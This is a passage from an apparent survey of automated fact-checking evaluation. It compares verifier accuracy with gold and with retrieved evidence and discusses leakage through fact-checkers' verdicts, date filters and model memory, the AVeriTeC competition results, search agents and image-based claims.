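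Lu and Setiawan then gave the model Qwen3-14B up to five of these answers per claim, taken first from only the answers they could date to before the claim and then from all the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Claims | Number | Only answers dated before the claim | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6 | 83.5 |
| At least one answer dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
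| All | 2,513 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

With no evidence, the model scored 75.3%. The full set of gold answers added about 9 points, and the answers known to predate the claim added about 3. Hindsight may account for only part of the other 6, because about nine in ten of the answers that the date rule excluded had no reliable date and may have been early enough. Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points, the difference in the middle row, as an upper bound on hindsight. This bound seems too low, because some of the claims in the first row may have had only late evidence, and the points lost on those would also be due to hindsight. The effect could be anywhere from very small to about 6 points.

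Not everyone counts evidence published after a claim as leakage. *RAEGNet* (2026), which presents a fake-news detector, excludes evidence that directly or indirectly states a verdict on the claim but accepts facts published later. That rule suits a fact-checker who starts work a week after a claim appears and can use anything published that week, but not a system meant to judge posts as they appear. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts that made this claim from April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A verifier with access to the later coverage could reach a different answer from one limited to what people knew in April 2020.

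### Gold evidence that states the verdict

Shukla and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much the fact-checker's conclusion helps a verifier. They removed the verdict and the commentary from PolitiFact articles but kept the facts. The final version of their paper reports that this lowered macro-F1 by 11.39% on average, while the July 2025 version reports 22%. Neither version makes clear whether this is a relative loss or a loss in points.

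The scores in the July version suggest that its 22% is a drop in percentage points of micro-F1, which here is the same as accuracy. Three small models lost 11, 23 and 32 points of micro-F1, an average of 22. Their macro-F1 fell by 26 points on average, about half its starting value. Shukla and colleagues also report a single result in both points and relative terms. The macro-F1 of their own system, RAV, with Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.450 to 0.377, which they describe as a drop of 7.36% (points) in one place and 16.3% (relative) in another.

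The 11.39% may also be in points, but the available scores don't confirm it. In the final version, the three systems built on Llama 3.1 70B lost 25, 38 and 3 points, an average of 22 points or a relative loss of 38%. The 11.39% average must include other systems that lost much less. The losses of individual systems are a better guide than the average, and they range from almost nothing to more than half of the score.

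Some of the loss may come from the choice of prompt. Shukla and colleagues compared seven prompts on the uncut articles and used the best one for all their tests of simple prompting, which favours the uncut articles. The choice mattered a lot, since the F1 score of Llama 3 8B ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 across the seven.

The edited articles may still help a verifier more than a search would. One claim in the collection is that a photo shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators deleted the sentence saying that it doesn't, but kept the statement that a photographer took the photo in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier. That fact was true before anyone made the claim, but a fact-checker had to find it and recognise that it disproved the claim. The edited article still includes the result of this work, so even cleaned gold evidence makes the gap wider than the search alone would.

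### Published fact-checks in the search results

Leakage into the search results has the opposite effect. It raises the score with retrieved evidence and so narrows the gap with gold evidence, as when Chen and colleagues lifted the restrictions on their search. DeVerna and colleagues' database summaries are an extreme case, because they end with the verdicts.

Glockner and colleagues measured how common leaked evidence was in MultiFC, a collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, paired with Google search results. They counted a result as leaked if it came from a fact-checking site or discussed whether the claim was true. Using automatic patterns, they flagged leaked results for about 70% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. Manual checks confirmed leakage for 97 of 100 flagged claims and found it for 32 of 100 unflagged ones. Based on these figures, a little over three-quarters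 of the claims probably had leaked evidence.

A small classifier trained on PolitiFact claims from this collection had a macro-F1 of 0.60 on claims with leaked evidence and 0.26 on the rest. On Snopes claims, where most labels are "false", leakage raised accuracy (69% against 57%) but not macro-F1. Glockner and colleagues also tested the same claims with and without the leaked evidence and confirmed that the classifiers relied on it.

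The simplest defence is to block a list of sites. *RW-Post* (2025) drops any result whose address contains a string such as "snopes" or "fact-check". *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (QuanTemp++) blocks more than 150 sites. But other pages repeat what fact-checkers write. One leaked result in MultiFC is a Pinterest page that calls a story about the country singer Merle Haggard's will fake news. For about 14% of the false claims in MultiFC, the patterns detected leakage only in a result's wording, not its address, so blocking sites would have missed it.

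### How often date filters fail

A date filter should also remove fact-checks, since they appear after the claim. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For each question, they collected about 100 pages with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded how much information from after that day each page contained.

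| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing information from after the cut-off | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Late information got through in four ways. Some sites had updated old pages, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Some old articles had sidebars with links to recent news. Some pages had wrong dates, including one "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page could also reveal an answer by what it left out. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war implied there had been none by 2024.

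The percentages for questions overstate the risk to a system that reads only a few pages, because a question counts as leaking if just one of its 100 pages leaks. On 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, an average of 2.6 pages did. But those pages are highly relevant, so a good retriever is likely to rank them near the top. On these questions, a model's forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.24 both with no retrieved pages and with pages free of late information. The score was 0.11 with only the pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it.

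Leakage may affect fact-checking less than forecasting, because later news answers a question about the future but often has no bearing on a claim about, for example, last year's unemployment rate. No one seems to have audited fact-checking claims in the same way. El Lahib and colleagues found that filters leak more when the cut-off is older. For cut-offs in 2021, 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. AVeriTeC's development claims date from 2020 or earlier, so live searches for them now will probably leak more than the ones its creators ran in 2023.

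QuanTemp++ combines a date filter with its list of blocked sites, and it seems much cleaner. Lu and Setiawan dated only 4.1% of its evidence to after the claim, and removing late evidence changed accuracy by 0.05 points. However, many of their dates came from the search engine's result snippets, so if the engine had misdated a page, both the filter and their audit could have missed the error.

### Verdicts that the model already knows

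A model that remembers a claim from its training can answer correctly even when the search finds nothing useful. This raises the score with poor evidence more than the score with good evidence, which narrows the gap between them. When Lu and Setiawan told Qwen3-14B to use only the evidence it was given, the difference in macro-F1 between the two sets of gold answers grew from 7.9 to 9.0 points, presumably because the model could no longer rely on memory when evidence was missing.

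To find out how much Qwen relied on memory, the researchers replaced the names in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and asked for verdicts without evidence. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of supported claims that the model got right fell from 42% to 13%. It now mostly answered "false", and always answering "false" would score 67.9% on these claims. They ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training data ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims were made. Its share of correct answers on supported claims rose, and they conclude that most of Qwen's drop occurred because it could no longer rely on memory, not because the claims had become harder to judge.

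The control is weak because GPT-2-XL scored only 60.6% on the original claims. The placeholders can also turn a true claim into nonsense. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person, which a model could reasonably label false. Knowing that Russia developed a vaccine is also different from remembering a fact-checker's verdict, though either would narrow the gap.

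The usual remedy is to test models on claims made after their training ended. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models, including GPT-5.2, to write a fact-check of each from memory. They then compared the evidence in these articles with that in professional fact-checks. Depending on the model and the measure of similarity, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially answerable from memory. Facts that were public before the models' training ended could settle many of the new claims.

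Models scored up to 11.34 macro-F1 points higher on claims they could answer from memory than on the others, and the models' ranking changed when He and colleagues removed those claims. On claims that none of the six could answer from memory, no model reached 56%. Memory also helped the models search more precisely, so it can raise scores with retrieved evidence without supplying the verdict directly. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since claims about familiar subjects may also be easier to check.

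Comparing accuracy before and after a training cut-off gives contradictory results. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on the most recent ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), it rose from 72.6% on claims from before the cut-off to 80.5% on later ones. Both studies used different claims for the early and late periods, so a change in the mix of topics or labels could easily outweigh the effect of memory.

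The wording of a claim can also reveal its label. When He and colleagues collected claims from fact-checkers' databases, some began with phrases such as "a fake video", which they had a language model remove. Such clues, like memory, help a verifier most when its evidence is poor. A score like Claude Opus 4.8's 81.0% on AVeriTeC without evidence could reflect knowledge of events, remembered verdicts or clues in the wording. On claims without these advantages, a system's evidence gap could be larger than researchers measure.

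### Good evidence that counts as a miss

Some systems lose points for finding evidence that the annotators didn't. The simplest case is the label "not enough information", which depends on the annotators' search as well as the claim. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims taken from chatbot answers. For each claim, annotators saw up to ten pages from 1,397 approved sites, such as those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They chose "not enough information" for the 559 claims that those pages neither supported nor contradicted. Only two claims in the benchmark had no pages, so the label nearly always means that the pages didn't settle the matter.

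A different search might have settled some claims labelled "not enough information". Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files, for example, and governments publish many of their statistics in that format. When they combined three annotators' labels, they let "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information", because one person may find what another missed. But if none of the annotators had seen a decisive page, a system that found one on the open web would still be marked wrong. That lowers the score with retrieved evidence and widens the gap with the gold-evidence score. It may explain a few of the errors that Pavlíček and colleagues' system made on such claims when it searched all of Wikipedia.

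Professional fact-checkers sometimes rate a claim false because no trustworthy evidence supports it, as they did in five of the 75 cases that Glockner and colleagues analysed. Given the same evidence, a verifier that follows its instructions would answer "not enough information".

Evidence-conditioned scores have a related problem. Gold evidence always matches itself, while retrieved evidence can fail the comparison because it validly supports the same verdict with different facts. *Ev2R* gives the example of a claim that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money from its diaspora. The annotators' evidence ranks Nigeria seventh and a system's evidence ranks it sixth, so both refute the claim even though the rankings differ.

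The AVeriTeC competition uses only one part of Ev2R, the share of gold facts that the system found. In the full method, a classifier also estimates the probability of the correct verdict from the claim and the system's evidence. The final score is the average of this probability and an F1 score, which combines the share of gold facts found with the share of the system's facts that the gold evidence supports. If the classifier gave "refuted" a probability of 0.9 for the Nigerian claim, the system would score 0.45 even if none of its facts matched the gold evidence.

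To test the method, teams from the 2024 competition rated evidence from one another's systems, producing 278 usable ratings. The raters agreed fairly well on which verdict a piece of evidence supported (Fleiss' kappa 0.73). The table shows how well several automatic scores correlated with the raters' judgments of whether a system's evidence led to the same verdict as the gold evidence. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 would mean no agreement.

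| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Full Ev2R score, using GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Classifier alone | 0.49 |
| Share of gold facts supported, using GPT-4o | 0.31 |
| Share of gold facts supported, using Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 |
| Share of gold facts supported, using Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.19 |
| Original AVeriTeC word-overlap score | −0.03 |

The full score matches people's judgments of the evidence much better than the original score, which had almost no relation to them. But its correlation of 0.50 is moderate, and nearly all of it comes from the classifier, which is designed to credit evidence that reaches the same verdict by a different route. The competition leaves out the classifier, and the part it keeps depends heavily on which model does the matching. Evidence-conditioned scores are therefore a poor basis for measuring the gap, though they are useful for catching verdicts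 with no real support.

### Two leaks in 100 claims

Leaks in gold evidence and in search results interact. Suppose a verifier gets 75 of 100 claims right with leak-free gold evidence and 60 right with leak-free search results, so the true gap is 15 points.

Now suppose that the gold answers for 20 of the claims restate the fact-checker's conclusion. The verifier would have got 12 of these right from the facts alone, but with the conclusion it gets all 20, which raises its gold score to 83. Suppose also that the search finds published fact-checks for 15 claims, of which the verifier would otherwise have got 5 right. It now gets all 15, which raises its score with retrieved evidence to 70.

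| Gold evidence | Search results | Correct with gold | Correct with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Leaks | Clean | 83 | 60 | 23 |
| Clean | Leaks | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Leaks | Leaks | 83 | 70 | 13 |

The last gap is close to the true one, although both scores behind it are wrong. The second row probably resembles many current tests, since their designers block fact-checking sites and late pages in the search but let annotators work from the fact-checker's article. If the model in the second row also remembered the answers to 10 claims on which its search had failed, its score with retrieved evidence would rise to 70 and the gap would again be 13, but for a different reason.

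### Why researchers still need a gold condition

Defenders of the gold condition can accept most of this and still argue that it is the only way to find out where errors arise. Pavlíček and colleagues could attribute 56 errors to the stages after the search only because they knew that the verifier had the annotators' complete evidence. Leakage strengthens that finding, because if gold answers partly give away the verdict, the errors that remain despite this help are harder to blame on the evidence. Clean gold evidence would probably expose more such errors, as Shukla and colleagues' cut articles did. Some of what looks like a retrieval problem in a leaky test may therefore be a weakness in the verifier that the leak hid.

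Leakage also can't explain all of the gap. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, gold evidence added fewer points on AVeriTeC than on SciFact and ClimateFEVER. AVeriTeC's gold evidence consists of answers drawn from a fact-checker's reasoning, while the other two use research abstracts and Wikipedia passages, which don't contain a fact-checker's verdict. If leaked conclusions were the main cause of the gap, AVeriTeC should have shown the largest gain.

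Niwa and colleagues recorded every page their annotators saw, so they could compare models given the right passage with models that first had to pick the right source from those pages. The spread between the six models they tested tripled when the models had to choose. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

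A gold condition of this kind is useful for diagnosis, but it does not predict accuracy in use. For the gap to be meaningful, researchers would have to apply the search's cut-off date and list of blocked sites to the annotators' evidence, and report the claim-only score alongside the scores for both kinds of evidence. Lu and Setiawan's work on dates shows that the cut-off date would be hard to apply to existing collections, since 60% of AVeriTeC's gold answers have no reliable publication date.

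## Whether more or better searching closes the gap

If failed searches cause most of the evidence gap, a better search should recover most of the accuracy gained from gold evidence, even with the same verifier. Pavlíček and colleagues gained almost nothing from their search controllers, but they used a small model. Other teams have tried stronger models and other search methods, and two competitions on AVeriTeC compared many of these systems on the same claims.

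### How the main designs search

InFact, which won the 2024 competition, uses GPT-4o to turn the claim into questions. For Griffith's claim about US emissions, GPT-4o might ask for the total in 2007 in one question and the change in 2018 in another. The system compares each question with passages in the knowledge store by meaning, and GPT-4o then answers the questions from the passages and gives a verdict.

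InFact is a version of an older system. Its designers added the question format to fit the competition's rules, which compared evidence in the form of questions and answers. *DEFAME* (2024), which presents the older system, reports that the two systems had comparable accuracy on the development claims, so the question format probably did little to improve InFact's verdicts.

HerO, which came second, has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim and uses them as search queries. An imaginary article about Griffith's claim would probably mention "million metric tons" and particular years, details that are missing from the claim but would appear on a useful page. Wrong figures in the article do little harm, because the system uses it only to search. BM25 picks candidate sentences, and a second model reranks them by meaning. A language model then writes a question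 to fit each piece of evidence, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the team trained for the task gives the verdict. The search may benefit from memorization if the real fact-check was in the language model's training data and the model reproduces it in the query.

Papelo asks one question at a time. A small model writes the first question, the system searches Google for it, and GPT-4o reads the answer and writes the next question. If the first search showed that US emissions fell until 2017, GPT-4o could ask what happened afterwards. A system that writes all its questions at the start can't adjust them to what it finds. Papelo never answers "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence", because GPT-4o chose those labels too often, so it gets the roughly one in seven test claims with those labels wrong.

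In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) let the model decide whether to search at all. The model first sees only the claim. If it is confident, it answers "true" or "false", and otherwise it writes a search query. The system adds the text snippets from Google's results to the evidence and prompts the model again, until the model is confident or reaches a search limit and must give a verdict. Xie and colleagues tested the system mostly on single statements from chatbots' answers and report slightly better verdicts than those of rival systems, with model costs 7.6 times lower and search costs 16.5 times lower.

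Their cost figures also show that the system searched little. With GPT-4o mini, the searches for 631 claims cost $0.44 at about $0.00105 each, or about 420 searches, so the model must have judged at least a third of the claims from memory. GPT-4o made about 1,400 searches on the same claims and did no better, with an F1 of 0.66 on false claims against 0.67 for GPT-4o mini. Stopping whenever the model repeated itself cut GPT-4o mini's search costs by a third and left its F1 scores almost unchanged. Extra searches therefore helped little here, but chatbots' statements are often about well-known facts, which a model can judge from memory more easily than a rumour from last week.

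### The competitions of 2024 and 2025

Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran the first competition in 2024, with 21 teams and about 2,200 hidden test claims. A verdict counted only if its evidence passed the original word-overlap threshold. The table lists the top five systems and the baseline, with the average overlap between each system's evidence and the gold evidence.

| System | How it searched | Evidence overlap | Final score |
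|---|---|---|---|
| InFact | Questions, knowledge store | 0.34 | 63% |
| HerO | Imaginary fact-checks, knowledge store | 0.35 | 57% |
| AIC CTU | The claim itself, knowledge store | 0.32 | 50% |
| Dunamu-ML | Questions, knowledge store | 0.35 | 50% |
| Papelo | Follow-up questions, Google | 0.30 | 48% |
| Baseline | The claim itself, knowledge store | 0.20 | 11% |

Dunamu-ML had the highest evidence overlap score, helped by a scraper that could read PDFs and video transcripts, but it finished 13 points behind InFact. The overlap score has almost no relation to people's judgments of the evidence, so these results can't show whether the top systems found about equally good evidence and differed mainly in how well they judged it.

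Among the lower-ranked systems, those with better evidence also tended to have better verdicts. Papelo's result matters for real use because the system came within 15 points of the winner without the knowledge store.

For the second competition, in 2025, Akhtar and colleagues wanted systems that a fact-checking organisation could afford. Every system had to use openly available models, run on a single graphics chip with 23 GB of memory and take no more than a minute per claim on average. It could search only the knowledge store. AIC CTU won with 33.17%, ahead of HerO 2 with 27.07% and SANCTUARY with 25.27%. (Usmanova and colleagues call SANCTUARY the runner-up, but it came third.)

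The winning system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), had the simplest search of the three, with the claim itself as the only query. It finds the 40 passages closest to the claim in meaning and keeps ten, chosen for both relevance and variety. It adds the text before and after each one, so the model reads up to 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages. The model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, then writes the questions and answers and gives the verdict in a single call. Ullrich and Drchal attribute the win mainly to the amount of text the model reads. Long prompts seem to help when most of the text is about the claim, though they lowered accuracy when Bernardelle and colleagues filled them with text about llamas.

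Akhtar and colleagues point out that the annotators' own questions helped build the knowledge store, so this result may not mean that writing search questions is unnecessary.

The organisers also had team members and volunteers rate 198 samples of the systems' evidence. The raters judged 79% of the samples very or mostly relevant to the claim, but 41% covered little or none of the gold evidence, so systems may often have reached the answer using different evidence.

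The raters also gave their own verdicts from the same evidence. When they thought it refuted the claim, the systems had answered "refuted" 77% of the time. When they thought it insufficient, the systems had answered "not enough information" only 24% of the time and had usually given a definite verdict. Better searching would make definite verdicts on insufficient evidence rarer, because fewer claims would lack enough evidence, but it wouldn't stop the systems from misjudging evidence that refutes a claim.

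### Why 63% and 33% cannot be compared

The winning score fell from 63% to 33% in a year, mainly because the organisers changed how they score evidence, from word overlap to the share of gold facts found. Under the old method, teams could raise their scores slightly by submitting duplicate questions. Ullrich and Drchal reprint the 2025 results under both methods.

| System, 2025 | Old method | New method |
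|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 41% | 33% |
| HerO 2 | 45% | 27% |
| SANCTUARY | 16% | 25% |
| FZIGOT | 46% | 24% |
| EFC | 49% | 20% |
| Checkmate | 38% | 20% |
| Baseline | 50% | 20% |

The baseline has the highest score under the old method and ties for the lowest under the new one. SANCTUARY's score rises by 9 points while the baseline's falls by 30, so no single correction would convert one year's scores into the other's.

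The claims also changed. The 2025 test used 1,000 claims from 2024, and 39% of them were about numbers, compared with 22% to 24% in the earlier test sets. Numerical claims were the hardest type for nearly every system in 2025. The 2024 competition may also have been easier because a date-format error let pages published after the claim, including some fact-checks of the same claims, into the knowledge store for the 1,215 newer claims. InFact scored 64% on those claims and 61% on the rest. Schlichtkrull and colleagues doubt that the error changed the ranking much, and some systems that used Google instead of the store also did better on the newer claims.

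AIC CTU entered nearly the same system in both years, so its scores show roughly how much each change mattered. It scored 50% in 2024, or 45% on the 1,000 claims with a clean store. In 2025 it scored 41% under the old scoring method and 33% under the new one. Of the 17 points lost, about 8 come from the new scoring method and 5 from leaving out the claims with the faulty store. The other 4 come from the newer claims, the smaller model and any other differences.

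The limits on models and hardware probably lowered this system's score only slightly. When the organisers ran the same pipeline with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in place of Qwen3, the score fell to 26.9% and 31.8%. Nobody had adapted the prompts to those models, so the test may understate their performance. Ullrich and Drchal also found little difference on the development claims, where the four model settings they tried scored between 39% and 42% with the same retrieved passages. The limits may have hurt HerO more, since its 2024 version relied on a much larger model.

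### A second search for Claude Opus 4.8

Neither competition tested its systems with gold evidence. Usmanova and colleagues did make that comparison, on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims they had used to test Claude Opus 4.8 under three conditions. In what they call a FIRE-style agent, the model reads three passages and either gives a verdict or asks for another search, in which case it gets eight passages and decides again.

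| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 38 |
| One search | 24 | 33 |
| FIRE-style agent | 30 | 31 |
| Gold evidence | 55 | 39 |

On AVeriTeC, one search fell 31 claims short of gold evidence, and a second search recovered 6 of them. On ClimateCheck, the second search lost two claims. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality limits even an agent. The small gain shows that this agent couldn't close the gap, but there are two reasons to think a more capable agent might do better.

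First, the model seldom used its second search. It asked for one on 16 AVeriTeC claims and 17 ClimateCheck claims. The agent got 33 AVeriTeC claims wrong, so in at least 17 of those errors the model gave its verdict after only three passages. The verifier decides when to stop searching. Many of those verdicts were probably "not enough information", which should prompt another search.

The second reason is that FIRE lets the model answer from memory before it searches, and this agent does not. Claude got 51 of these claims right from memory, so an agent that followed FIRE's order might well have scored far above 30. That score would be weak evidence about search, however, because most of the right answers would have needed none. The second round also used the same weak word-matching index.

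### Web agents and knowledge graphs

*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu et al., 2024) reports larger gains on political claims. The main model has no internet access but can send queries to a second model that does. The second model never sees the claim and returns a summary of what it found. The main model can send any number of queries before it answers "true" or "false". The claims come from LIAR-New, a collection based on PolitiFact. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five runs.

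| Main model | No search | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58.4 | 57.5 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.9 | 58.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 47.8 | 68.3 | +20.5 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 58.9 | 71.7 | +12.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 | 71.3 | +7.2 |

Tian and colleagues say that the benefit generally grows with the strength of the main model. The biggest gain, for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, is the least certain, because they tested that model on only 100 claims, against 588 for most of the others, and its scores varied widely between runs. When they gave the claim directly to the searching model (Cohere's chatbot), it scored 63.9, well below the best combinations of main and searching models. This suggests that a model that can reason about what to look for gets more out of the same search tool.

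PolitiFact has published an article on each of these claims, so some of the gain may come from leakage. However, Tian and colleagues found that the system did not rely heavily on any one source. They also tested FEVER and three other collections, and report that search left scores level on several datasets and that searching for some kinds of missing information can do more harm than good.

A different approach is to change what the system searches. In *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) start from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. Their system finds the people and things named in the claim and follows their links outward. At each step, a language model keeps only the links that seem relevant. If the facts are not enough, the system searches the web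 and adds what it finds to the graph.

Scores in this test are balanced accuracy on two labels, so guessing would give 50%. On FEVER, GPT-4o scored 55.3% without evidence, FIRE 90.6% and the new system 91.9%. On AVeriTeC they scored 61.5%, 72.8% and 73.2%, so the new system's lead over FIRE there is too small to matter.

Gong and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Adding the graph to web search raised the score from 79.6% to 85.4% on FEVER but lowered it from 72.4% to 69.4% on AVeriTeC. The full system, which also chooses its own next step and uses tuned prompts, scored 73.2% on AVeriTeC. A graph of encyclopaedic facts suits claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia, but it adds little when checking a politician's recent statements.

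Their figures for LIAR-New are inconsistent. The main results give the full system 81.3%, but the breakdown by component gives it 70.8%, which is below FIRE's 72.8%. The HOVER figures also differ, at 72.8% and 69.8%. Until someone resolves this, the large lead on political claims is not reliable evidence that structured search helps.

This test comes close to a gold comparison on PUBHEALTH, the collection of health claims. GPT-4o scored 67.0% when it was meant to have the supplied evidence, and the new system, which also runs on GPT-4o, scored 72.8% with evidence it found itself. However, it isn't clear what GPT-4o read, because the list of datasets marks PUBHEALTH as having no supplied evidence. If GPT-4o did have supplied evidence, search more than closed the gap.

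### Built-in search in recent models

Many recent models come with their own search tool, but the few tests of these tools on claims mostly use models from 2024. In results that Putta and colleagues published in October 2025, search raised GPT-4o from 53.2% to 74.6% on AVeriTeC's development claims and GPT-4o mini from 46.8% to 70.4%. Leaked fact-checks probably account for some of these gains. Search also helped the GPT models a great deal on PolitiFact claims.

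Tests of newer models in 2026 have mostly used questions instead of claims, so they show whether a model finds an answer but not whether it would judge a misleading statement correctly.

Search helps most when the model doesn't know the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (October 2026) divided questions into those that models could answer from memory and those outside their knowledge. Without search, accuracy was 98.5% to 99.5% on the first group and 19% to 39% on the second, where models often declined to answer. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% on the second group and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 59%, while Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing. Some of the questions had wrong or outdated answer keys, so even a perfect search would score below 100%.

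Search may change little on ordinary requests for information. In August, *WildSEEK* (2026) reported that turning on search raised GPT-5.4's factuality score by 0.006 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.026.

Accuracy depends on the search tool as well as the model. *LiveNewsBench* (February 2026) tested models on questions about recent news, once with the researchers' own search software and once with the search tool from each model's maker. GPT-5.2 was 16% more accurate with OpenAI's tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 42% less accurate with Anthropic's. The researchers could only guess at the reasons because the companies reveal little about how their tools work.

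Models given the same tools still perform very differently. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (May 2026) gave 13 models identical search tools and hard research questions. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 points out of 100 with 41 tool calls per question, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 58 with 42. GLM 5.1 averaged 42 points with 62 calls, about the same score as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made 18 calls. As with FIRE's GPT models, the number of searches did not predict the score well.

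### A test that would settle the question

The missing experiment would test one recent model on the same claims with no evidence, with live search and with gold evidence. The claims would have to be newer than the model's training data. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives GPT-5.4's cut-off as the end of August 2025, so He and colleagues' 901 claims from late 2025 would be new to that model. Annotators would have to write gold evidence for these claims under the same date limit and with the same blocked sites as the live search.

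The researchers would also need to record what the search found. Gemini's built-in search doesn't reveal its results, so a test of Gemini would need another tool. The researchers should measure the share of gold facts that the search found, rather than recall of particular pages, and have people judge whether the rest of the evidence was enough to support a verdict.

A sample of 63 claims is too small to reliably detect a gap of 10 points or less. If a model is right under only one of two conditions on a quarter of the claims, a study would need about 190 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, and nearly 800 for a 5-point gap.

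If the search found most of the gold facts and accuracy still fell well short of the gold score, the problem would be how the model reads and weighs what it finds. If the search found few of them and the errors were mainly on claims with missing gold facts, search would be the part to improve. High accuracy with few gold facts found would mean the model had found other good evidence or could answer without any, and its score without evidence would help show which.

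## Whether the gap differs for claims with images

Most tests that compare gold and retrieved evidence use text-only claims, but Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AVERIMATEC*, cite an estimate that about 80% of online claims involve media, most often images. An image may be genuine but years old, show different people from those the caption names, or have been altered or generated. To check such a claim, a system usually has to find the image's source, and the caption may contain no words that help find it.

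### Tracing one photograph

Cao and colleagues' AVerImaTeC collection includes a Facebook post from 12 August 2020 with a photograph of Kamala Harris between two people. The text says that they are her parents and that she is not a black American. The annotators found that the photograph was taken at the 2016 Pratham gala, that the two people are supporters named Suneil and Rohini Parulekar, and that Harris's mother died in 2009. They labelled the claim "refuted".

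Searching for the words of the post would probably return pages about Harris's parents, which have no reason to mention the gala. Finding the gala takes a reverse image search, which uses the picture itself as the query. Ullrich and Drchal (2026) describe how their system does this in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*:

1. The system sends the picture to Google Lens, which returns up to 30 web pages, each with a thumbnail of the matching image.
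2. A scraper downloads each page and extracts its text.
3. A program estimates when each page appeared, and the system discards pages newer than the claim.
4. The system gives the language model the text of the first nine remaining pages, with a note that each page carried an image similar to the claim's. It leaves out the thumbnails, which the model could confuse with the claim's own picture.

For the Harris photograph, the search succeeds if one of the nine pages is a report on the gala that names the people in the picture. It fails if Google Lens mostly returns other copies of the Facebook post, because Facebook and Instagram block scrapers and those pages come back empty. Ullrich and Drchal often got no results for older claims, such as those from 2022, or for explicit pictures. Later fact-checks would explain the photograph, but the date filter is meant to remove them.

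A system could also reach the correct verdict for the whole post, "refuted", without finding the gala, because Harris has Jamaican and Indian parents, which is enough to refute the second half. That verdict would count as correct under plain accuracy even though the system had learned nothing about the photograph.

### The AVerImaTeC collection

Cao and colleagues started from 2,353 fact-checking articles and ended with 1,297 claims that pair text with one or more images. They followed AVeriTeC's annotation method. Annotators used image search to answer 54% of the questions and were not allowed to use pages published after the claim.

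AVerImaTeC leaves out claims with manipulated pictures, which made up about 4% of the image claims the researchers found. Its results therefore apply to old and miscaptioned pictures but not to altered ones. Search may do worse on fully generated pictures, which may have no earlier copy.

The labels are even more lopsided than AVeriTeC's. Refuted claims make up 95.3% of the training set, 92.8% of the development set and 78.1% of the test set. The development set has only four supported claims. The 352-claim test set has about 49 supported claims, 21 without enough evidence and 7 with conflicting evidence.

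### Gold and retrieved evidence in the 2025 baselines

The baseline system writes five questions about a claim and picks a tool to answer each one: a text search, an image search, a reverse image search, or looking at the picture. Cao and colleagues ran it on the live web with four combinations of models, then gave the same verifiers the annotators' evidence. The table shows test-set results in percent. The balanced accuracy figures come from the published accuracies on the four labels, and the last column gives the range over three ways of writing the questions.

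| Models | Gold evidence, accuracy | Gold evidence, balanced accuracy | Retrieved evidence, evidence-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82 | 57 | 13–17 |
| Qwen 2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL | 78 | 49 | 8–9 |
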